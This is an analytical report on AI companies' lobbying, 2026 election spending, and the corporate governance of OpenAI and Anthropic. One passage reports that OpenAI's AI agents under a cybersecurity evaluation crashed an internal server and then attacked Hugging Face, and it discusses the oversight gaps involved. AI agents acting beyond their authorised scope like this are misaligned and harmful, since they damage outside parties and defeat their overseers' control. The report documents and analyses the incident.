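Many safety campaigners think the companies call for regulation in general but resist specific rules. Their main example is California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to follow a safety plan and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue a careless developer before anyone was hurt.

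In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. It wanted the state to sue only after a catastrophe had occurred or was imminent, and companies to decide for themselves how to prevent one. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, called this a "cynical procedural move", arguing that the amendments would send the bill back through more committees, any of which could stop it. Anthropic said it wanted to focus the bill on frontier safety and avoid requirements that could not keep up with the technology. It argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, and said it had found many ambiguities in its own policy when first applying it to a product.

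Legislators accepted most of Anthropic's requests. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the company never formally endorsed it. OpenAI opposed the bill and said such rules should come from the federal government. Newsom vetoed it. According to Xinhua, he said the bill applied strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings.

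Anthropic's worry about immature standards was reasonable, since a law could have locked in tests that researchers soon found useless. But the threat of later penalties does little to prevent a catastrophe that no developer could pay for. Anthropic had also warned that models might become dangerous without much notice, so a rule that applied only once harm was imminent might come too late. The dispute fits Yandle's theory well, because campaigners and Anthropic split when the bill would have let the state overrule developers' safety decisions, then agreed again the following year on SB 53, which mainly required disclosure.

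The RAISE Act followed a similar course. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reports that the bill passed by the legislature required developers to have safety protocols, report incidents and ensure that their models posed no unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Clark objected in June 2025 that fines of millions of dollars for minor violations could threaten smaller companies. Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, replied that this warning was misleading because the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Bores had the stronger argument. The governor later negotiated a version closer to SB 53, without the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it.

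OpenAI has changed its position more often. In May 2023, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models. The next month, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to loosen parts of its AI Act. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. In September 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua. OpenAI supported strict rules most strongly when a law was unlikely to pass soon or when its reputation had been damaged.

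OpenAI also put pressure on campaigners. In 2025, it subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small nonprofit that supported SB 53, and sought his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it was investigating whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, had funded its critics. Calvin said Musk had no part in Encode's work on the bill. Campaigners understandably considered the demand intimidation, since messages about state legislation had little obvious connection with the lawsuit.

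Sacks and the safety campaigners could both be partly right if a company wanted light rules for itself and heavy ones for its competitors. Anthropic's record on state laws doesn't fit this neatly, because the laws it supported are light for everyone and exempt most small competitors. Its record on chips fits better, because the burden there falls on Chinese developers.

### Money in the 2026 elections

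Two groups with links to rival AI companies spent more than $100 million on the midterm elections. Leading the Future began in August 2025 and says it supports candidates who favour a "consistent national regulatory framework for AI" (Leading the Future, 2025). Public First, founded by the former congressmen Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, supports stricter oversight. Both work largely through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

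| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Reported funds | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Supported candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

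The table's figures for spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its figures for funds come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which reported that Anthropic gave half of Public First's money, or about $40 million. That is about 0.06% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the company could easily afford it whatever its motive.

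Early reports overstated some of the donations to Leading the Future. Popular Information wrote in December 2025 that Brockman had given the group $50 million and Andreessen and Horowitz another $50 million. Election records showed $25 million from the Brockmans and $12.5 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz in 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). NDTV Profit reports that Brockman later dropped plans to give another $25 million after strong objections from OpenAI's employees. The Brockmans gave $50 million to political causes in total, mostly Republican ones, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). The Brockmans donated their own money, whereas Anthropic gave company money, so OpenAI can distance itself from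 Leading the Future more easily than Anthropic can from Public First.

Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to oppose state AI rules. Leading the Future's first advertisement praised a Texas Republican without directly mentioning AI. A group that doesn't tell voters what it is campaigning about is probably trying to gain influence over politicians rather than persuade the public about regulation. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm that can pay for advertisements about political issues without naming its donors. According to HR NEWS, the groups calling for tougher rules also have a transparency problem.

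Bores lost his primary in June. Leading the Future's spending may have contributed, but Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote AI laws in Colorado and California, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Public First had given $3 million to a committee that supported Wiener. Leading the Future's higher success rate means little because it supported many candidates in safe seats. A few days before the November vote, an analysis by The Intercept, cited by HR NEWS, found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

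Voters had become wary of AI by then. Two-thirds of those in NBC's exit poll said it would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reported. That makes Anthropic's donations harder to interpret. A company that expected public opinion to turn against AI could support regulation to have allies in office later, or simply because it agreed with the candidates.

### What advocacy costs Anthropic

Anthropic told investors that its views on safety might harm its business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an Axios report of 26 October 2026 that the prospectus warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Politico found a passage mentioning criticism by "influential political figures". Anthropic says it could face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts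 and in visa decisions for its staff. It does not name Trump, but Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios's judgement that "the subtext is clear" and that the company doesn't plan to change its behaviour.

Anthropic has warned investors that the government's opinion of the company could also affect its commercial customers and partners. According to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, this appears broader than companies' usual warnings that political changes could hurt them. Government contracts provide less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so losing them alone would not matter much. The larger danger is a government action that affects other customers, as the Pentagon's supply-chain designation did.

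In June 2026, Amodei published an essay on how governments should respond to advanced AI. The next day, the Commerce Department placed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, Mint reported. The department later lifted the restrictions. The timing doesn't show that the department was punishing Amodei for his essay, but the episode shows how much a government can harm a company that depends on its newest models.

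These setbacks count against the idea that Anthropic supports regulation only for profit. A company that cared only about its 2026 sales would probably have kept quieter, as several competitors did. The setbacks are easier to reconcile with long-term self-interest, since Anthropic might accept a hostile administration for a few years if it expected voters and later governments to reward its position. The prospectus doesn't reveal Anthropic's motive, because the company would have listed the political risk in either case.

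### Leicht's argument that Anthropic's roles conflict

The policy writer Anton Leicht makes a different criticism in *Anthropic Against Itself*. He argues that Anthropic is less believable because it is trying to be a frontier developer, a neutral source of information about AI, an advocate for particular laws and a political outsider in the Trump era, all at once. His criticism doesn't depend on bad motives, since he thinks well-meaning people made each of these choices.

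As a developer, Anthropic has information that few others have. If a model nearly caused a disaster inside a company, only that company might know. A warning from a developer is also more credible than one from a campaigner, because a developer normally loses by admitting that its product is dangerous. Selling models already conflicts somewhat with publishing research, since a paper may reveal a method and usage data may show competitors which markets to target. Leicht thinks Anthropic could manage this conflict if it did only these two things.

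When Anthropic lobbies for a law, opponents suspect that it publishes only the findings that support that law. They discount its warnings, which gives Anthropic a reason to publish more alarming ones, and opponents then discount those too. This can happen even if Anthropic doesn't exaggerate. In late 2025, Anthropic published a report on hackers who had used Claude. It had recently endorsed SB 53, and Clark had described a strategy of using transparency to gain support for further rules. Critics treated the report as part of its lobbying.

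Distance from the Trump administration weakens Anthropic's other roles. It makes the company's research look partisan, reduces its lobbyists' influence, and can harm its business through decisions on export rules and federal support for data centres. Leicht concludes that Anthropic should cut back on politics and protect its position as a trusted source, because others can lobby but few can supply the information it does. He also advised it to ensure that political groups did not depend too heavily on one AI company's money. Anthropic instead provided half of Public First's funds.

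Leicht's argument about credibility is convincing, but silence on policy may not be the best remedy. Outside testers can confirm a warning without relying on Anthropic's reputation, as the UK's AI Security Institute partly did with Claude Mythos Preview. Leicht also assumes Anthropic has years to rebuild trust, though he acknowledges that a company that expects AI to transform society very soon might reasonably use its influence now. If Anthropic stopped lobbying, legislators would hear more from developers that oppose regulation. Leicht doubts this would matter much, because he thinks SB 53 would probably have passed without Anthropic's support.

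### When a self-interested rule is still a good one

A company can gain from a rule that the public also needs. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, began to support international limits on them in 1986, when it was well placed to sell the substitutes. Governments agreed to limit the chemicals the following year, and the ozone layer has since begun to recover. DuPont's commercial interest was a good reason to examine the details of the agreement, but not to reject it.

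In AI laws, the best way to prevent regulatory capture can conflict with safety. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 protects start-ups from costs that large companies can easily bear. But a small company could release a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, and SB 53's main duties would not apply to it. Anthropic's 2026 framework starts from capability instead, and adds revenue and spending thresholds to cover very large developers. Opponents can see this as a threat to small open-model developers, while supporters can say it closes a gap. Who is right depends partly on how soon small developers will have models with dangerous abilities and whether the proposed tests would detect them, and examining either side's motives can't answer those questions.

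Whether a rule is justified depends on how much harm it prevents, what burdens it imposes, and whether a rule that restricted competition less would work as well. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so researchers can start to examine how much developers spend on complying with it, whether it has delayed open-weight releases, and whether the incident reports have led anyone to fix a problem. If they found high compliance costs for newcomers and no useful reports, the critics would be right about the law even if Anthropic had endorsed it in good faith.

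Judging the companies' motives requires other evidence. If they published every amendment they propose, including those they send privately to legislators, outsiders could compare their lobbying with their public statements. American lobbying disclosures usually name the bills and the amount spent but not the changes a company asked for. A company's position on rules that would hurt it more than its competitors would be especially informative. For Anthropic, such a rule might require independent approval that would delay the next Claude model, or create an exemption that would help open-weight developers take some of its customers. If Anthropic supported such a rule in private as well as in public, and still supported it once the losses began, self-interest would be a poor explanation.

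## What do public benefit status and nonprofit control require?

Directors of a public benefit corporation may give up profit for the public good, but the law rarely requires them to. OpenAI's nonprofit has stronger formal powers, including the power to stop a model's release. But when its board removed the company's chief executive in 2023, staff and investors forced it to reverse the decision within five days.

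### What Delaware's statute asks of directors

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance stockholders' interests with those of other people and a stated public benefit, but Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* doesn't rank these interests or specify how much profit a given benefit is worth.

Directors are hard to sue for balancing interests badly. A decision is lawful if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict. Without a conflict, failing to balance the interests does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, says it does. The company can therefore usually protect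 its directors from having to pay damages.

The statute gives the public no right to sue over how directors strike the balance. Someone harmed by a model could still sue under other laws, such as those on negligence, but not on the ground that the directors neglected the public benefit. Stockholders can sue on this ground only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

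Anthropic is listed, so a safety group could gain the right to sue by buying $2 million of its shares, though it would still have to show that no sensible person could approve the decision it was challenging. OpenAI is unlisted, and investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (Interfax-Ukraine, *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*), so the 2% stake needed to sue would cost $25 billion. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that OpenAI had submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June but had not decided when to list. A listing would make it far easier for stockholders to sue, but most people who buy shares want the company to make more profit rather than be more cautious.

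Directors must also report to stockholders at least every two years on how well the company has promoted its public benefit. The report must include objectives, standards for measuring progress, and facts based on those standards. But the board chooses the objectives and standards, and the statute doesn't require the company to publish the report or have an outsider check it. A developer could aim to publish 50 safety papers, publish them, and report success without discussing how dangerous its models had become.

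### A profitable but risky model

Suppose a public benefit corporation has finished a model that would earn $3 billion in profit over the next six months. Its safety team estimates a 1% chance that the model will help someone cause a disaster, and thinks six more months of work would reduce that to 0.2%. The directors read the evidence and vote to delay the release. A stockholder who sues over the lost $3 billion will almost certainly lose, because a sensible person could approve of the delay.

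Now suppose the directors read the same evidence and vote to release the model, arguing that it will help medical researchers and that a less careful rival will soon sell something similar. A stockholder who sues to force a delay will probably lose too, because a sensible person could also approve of the release. The stockholder would have a better chance of winning if the directors had refused to read the safety team's report, or if one of them owned much of a business that was waiting for the model.

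Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) explains that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation have traditionally had a duty to maximise value for stockholders. They could still delay the model, because courts rarely second-guess business decisions and the directors could argue that a disaster would ruin the company. They would face more legal risk if they admitted that the delay would cost stockholders money even in the long run. In 2010, a Delaware court struck down a measure that craigslist's founders had adopted to protect the classified advertising site's community-minded culture from eBay, a minority stockholder. The court held that directors of a for-profit corporation could not openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for stockholders.

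Public benefit status removes this legal risk, so directors can admit that they are giving up money to protect other people. The board of a public benefit corporation could also sell the company for less to a buyer it considered safer, whereas an ordinary board selling for cash normally has to seek the highest price.

### How a company can drop the status

CNBC reported in August 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI had registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk had sued OpenAI earlier in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose. Nevada's law differs from Delaware's, but both let a founder who controls enough votes end the company's public benefit duties.

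Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) had a section on special votes for certain amendments and mergers, and a company then needed the approval of two-thirds of its voting shares to give up public benefit status. Legislators repealed that rule in 2020, and a simple majority is now normally enough unless the company's certificate requires more.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with no shareholders. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes that the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone.

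Donations did not cover OpenAI's computing costs, so in 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but limited their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above that cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. OpenAI told investors that its mission came before profit and that they should think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

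The cap reduced what investors could gain from extraordinary success, which might have made them less eager to race towards it. But it did little to weaken the ordinary pressure to grow, because a company can become very large before its investors make 100 times their money.

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors, Ilya Sutskever and three who did not work for OpenAI, made the decision. No investor had a vote, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

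Staff and investors had other ways to pressure the board. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, eventually including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them also stood to lose money, because investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

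The board had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it had no way to keep the staff who made the company valuable. It is less clear whether the crisis was a conflict between safety and profit. According to OpenAI's summary of a review that the law firm WilmerHale conducted for the new board, the dismissal was not caused by concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI did not publish the full review. The departing directors had given staff little explanation, so a board that had shown employees evidence of a serious danger might have won more support.

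### The fight over the new structure

Investors then made some of their money conditional on OpenAI restructuring. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if the company did not restructure within two years. A $40 billion round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank in 2025 could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to let a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit funded work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics that includes former OpenAI employees. A separate group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect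 OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition contained "serious misconceptions". OpenAI had already dropped the most controversial part of its plan by announcing on 5 May 2025, after talks with Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, that the nonprofit would stay in control.

Critics replied that this control might mean little. Not For Private Gain pointed out that Delaware's statute only requires directors to balance the mission against other interests, so the new corporation's directors would not have to put the mission first unless its certificate required them to. The attorneys general accepted this argument for decisions about safety and security, but not for other decisions, such as lobbying.

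OpenAI completed the change, which it called a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest. The change removed the caps on investors' returns. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today".

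### What the Foundation gave up and what it holds

The Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion at the time, but people disagreed about whether this was a fair price. Before the change, the nonprofit owned only about 2% of the company outright, according to Not For Private Gain, but it also had a right to all profits above the caps. The 26% was an excellent exchange if OpenAI never grows enough to reach the caps, but if the company becomes worth many trillions of dollars, the nonprofit will have given up most of the gain. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported. Outsiders can't settle the question because OpenAI has not published the details of the caps.

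The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's value rises at least tenfold. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed, because the paper treats 15 years as the deadline for that rise. OpenAI's *Our structure* instead describes an increase of more than tenfold "after 15 years". If the share price counts only at the end of that period, the warrant still rewards growth, but long-term growth more than haste.

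The OpenAI Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. The total of about $167 billion made it the largest American charity by estimated assets. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

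Not For Private Gain put the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If that figure used OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the Foundation owned about 23% of the company, and the same share would have been worth roughly $290 billion at the November valuation.

The Foundation's control comes from a separate type of share, called Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. The Foundation would keep those rights even if new investors reduced its stake to 5%, unless its own board chose to give up the Class N shares.

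Other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 23% against a removal, nearly nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Stockholders could therefore remove a director they considered too cautious, but they would struggle to gain control of the board.

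The nonprofit also lost some of its power. Before the change, it managed the business through its control of the company, and OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, so OpenAI could have decided not to sell it. Not For Private Gain notes that this exclusion is gone. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the verified arrival of AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore shares some of its most valuable secrets with a large stockholder that has its own AI business.

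### The attorneys general's conditions

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to oppose the recapitalisation in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a signed agreement that neither side can end alone, and a court in San Francisco would hear any dispute. The table lists the main conditions in the California and Delaware documents.

| Subject | Condition | Position in late 2026 |
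|---|---|---|
| Directors | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and may remove them | Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board |
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits | By September, OpenAI had not published which decisions this covers |
| Safety committee | It belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow | Its chair has testified to two formal requests for a delay |
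| Separate directors | Within a year, two directors, including the committee's chair, must serve only the Foundation | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the second in September |
| Public report | The company must report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | The first report was due around the end of October |
| Notice | The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | Would apply to any such change before or after a listing |

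The condition on safety decisions goes much further than Delaware's statute. Under it, OpenAI's directors could not weigh the $3 billion in profit from the risky model in the earlier example against the danger. But they could still argue that releasing the model served the mission because a careless rival would otherwise take the lead. OpenAI has argued since 2018 that it must be at the cutting edge to fulfil its mission, and staying there takes revenue. A director who sincerely believed this could treat the $3 billion as a means of benefiting humanity.

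The committee's powers are also partly secret. The agreement gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The full description is in a board document from September 2024 that OpenAI has not published, so stockholders, staff and the public can't tell whether, for example, the committee has to approve a risky internal test or only a public release.

### The first year under the conditions

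The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody at the company had resisted, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee has real influence, but he did not establish how long the delays lasted or what they cost. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee or that the committee has asked for little, since a company can easily accept a week's delay for more data.

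The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents was a harder test. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its tests three days later, and the attack followed that weekend. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The harm came from models under test, so a power to stop public releases would not have prevented it.

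*Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone specifically to oversee the company. The committee's members serve part-time, so they probably depend on OpenAI's staff to tell them what needs their attention. The Foundation has the right to demand reasonable help from the company without paying for it, and its board makes the final decision if the two disagree. The directors could use this right to get better information.

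Most of those directors also sit on the company's board. They have to attend yearly training on their separate duties to the two organisations, but training can't remove a conflict of interest. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by critics of the restructuring, calls Christiano's appointment "the bare minimum".

*OpenAI Report Card* also alleges self-dealing. It cites court documents showing that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. No court has ruled on the allegation. Under Delaware's statute, those shares could create a conflict of interest in decisions about Cerebras. They are a weaker reason to distrust decisions about a model's safety, although slower development would probably reduce OpenAI's demand for chips.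 California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face attack and may also find out whether the committee received the information it needed.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. He sought up to $134 billion and the removal of Altman and Brockman, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). He also asked the court to undo the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI replied that his donations had come with no conditions, that he had once supported a for-profit structure, and that he was trying to damage a competitor of xAI.

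On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including one that Microsoft had helped OpenAI to breach its duties. Musk said he would appeal. The separate question of whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law was still unresolved that month, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026).

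The verdict therefore left open whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission and whether a nonprofit may turn a charitable project into a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It did show how hard it is for a private person to enforce a charitable mission. Because a company can move away from its mission in many small steps, a person may not have enough evidence to sue until it is too late.

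American law mostly leaves attorneys general to enforce a charity's purpose, with narrow exceptions for people such as some donors and directors. Musk also had far more money to sue than most people who might object, and a commercial reason to do so. Gonzalez Rogers had earlier refused to stop the restructuring while the case continued. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* described her as clearly hesitant to undo the attorneys general's work. If other judges are as hesitant, private critics will have little chance of overturning a deal that the attorneys general have accepted.

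### Can a nonprofit control a company that has to keep growing?

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The argument for his view is that a board can control a company's shares without controlling what makes the company valuable. OpenAI's researchers can leave, and many own shares that gain value when it grows. Investors can withhold money, which OpenAI still needs because it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A board that blocked growth for long could lose its staff and funding before a court could act.

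The events of 2023 support this argument, but they don't prove that every attempt at control would fail. Removing a popular chief executive without a clear explanation threatened what the employees had worked for. Delaying one model for stated safety reasons would threaten much less. Some employees might even support a delay, since some OpenAI staff signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement in July. Kolter's testimony also suggests that the nonprofit can now win smaller disputes.

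The Foundation has its own reason to want OpenAI to grow, since almost all its wealth is in the company. A long delay that halved OpenAI's value would also halve what the Foundation could give to medical research or AI safety, and its directors could sincerely see that as a loss to the mission. Selling part of the stake would reduce this conflict, and the Foundation would keep its control because its power over the board comes from the Class N shares.

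Defenders of the 2025 agreement can reply that the attorneys general, who are outside the company, can now enforce its mission. They don't own shares, and employees can't pressure them by threatening to resign. Their objections have already led OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, even though the company wanted to free its business from that control and investors had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on a restructuring. The investors accepted this and later put in much more money, which is good evidence that nonprofit control doesn't necessarily drive capital away.

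An attorney general is better able to protect the Foundation's formal powers than to make its directors use them. If OpenAI tried to abolish the Class N shares, California would receive notice and could go to court, although the agreement gives it no automatic veto. But if the safety committee failed to ask a difficult question about a new model, the attorneys general might never find out. They meet senior OpenAI staff every three months and members of the Foundation's board twice a year, but much of what they learn comes from OpenAI itself. They would also have to persuade a judge that the directors had breached their duties, not just made a debatable judgement about a technology few people understand.

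California also has some interest in OpenAI's growth. In the agreement, the company promised to keep its headquarters in the state, and the text mentions thousands of jobs, more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits, and future tax revenue. The attorneys general of both states are elected, so a successor might care less about the mission or have other priorities. Even a determined attorney general could not order researchers to stay or investors to keep funding the company. If the committee blocked a finished and profitable model for six months, the state could defend the committee's right to do so, but OpenAI would still have to survive the delay.

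## Who controls Anthropic now that its shares are publicly traded?

Seven founders and a trust control Anthropic, and the investors who bought its shares in November 2026 cannot outvote either. The founders direct 50.1% of the votes on most questions that go to shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. This protects Anthropic from investors who would put growth ahead of safety, but it leaves outsiders few ways to correct the founders if they do so themselves.

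The listing raised about $107 billion, including proceeds from a private sale of shares. Shortly before the listing, The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion, which would make it the most valuable public benefit corporation in the world.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic separates the right to vote from the right to profit by issuing five classes of shares.

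| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | General matters, with one vote per share and at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The LTBT | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
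| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders own | General matters, including the election of the other directors, with 50.1% of the total | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Issuing more shares doesn't reduce the founders' share of the vote. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares to buy another company, each existing Class A share would have half as much of the vote, but the single Class F share would still have 50.1%. Amazon and Google can't gain general votes by investing more while they hold Class N shares, which normally become Class A shares only when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon has also capped its stake at 12%.

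Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can normally direct the 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Some decisions need a larger majority, according to the news site Libnanews. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares.

The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that these shares give each founder another 1.6% of the total vote, so the seven control about 61% when they agree. Together they could defeat a proposal for a yearly outside audit of Anthropic's safety work even if every other shareholder supported it.

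The founders had no extra votes until just before the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August on a plan to give them these votes, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that the company was asking shareholders to approve it. In Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer who compared seven drafts of the prospectus notes that the first had no founder share and left control with the trust.

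Adding the share before the listing gave the founders some legal protection. Anthropic's new investors bought shares that already carried the limit, so they can hardly claim that the founders later took votes away from them. Cloudflare's founders, by contrast, tried to strengthen their control seven years after the internet company went public and ended up in court in Delaware.

### The trust and the directors it has chosen

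Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023 and chose its first five trustees. Under the rules Anthropic described then, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. At first, the trust could elect only one director, but it gained the power to elect more as time passed and Anthropic raised more money.

Of the first five trustees, only Neil "Buddy" Shah remains. He chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

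None of the four trustees is known mainly for research on AI safety. Paul Christiano, who is known for it, left the trust in 2024 to work for the US government and joined the board of OpenAI's Foundation in September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. This need not be a fatal weakness, since trustees choose directors and don't assess models themselves. But if safety staff and management have a technical dispute that the trustees can't judge, the trustees will have to decide whose account to believe.

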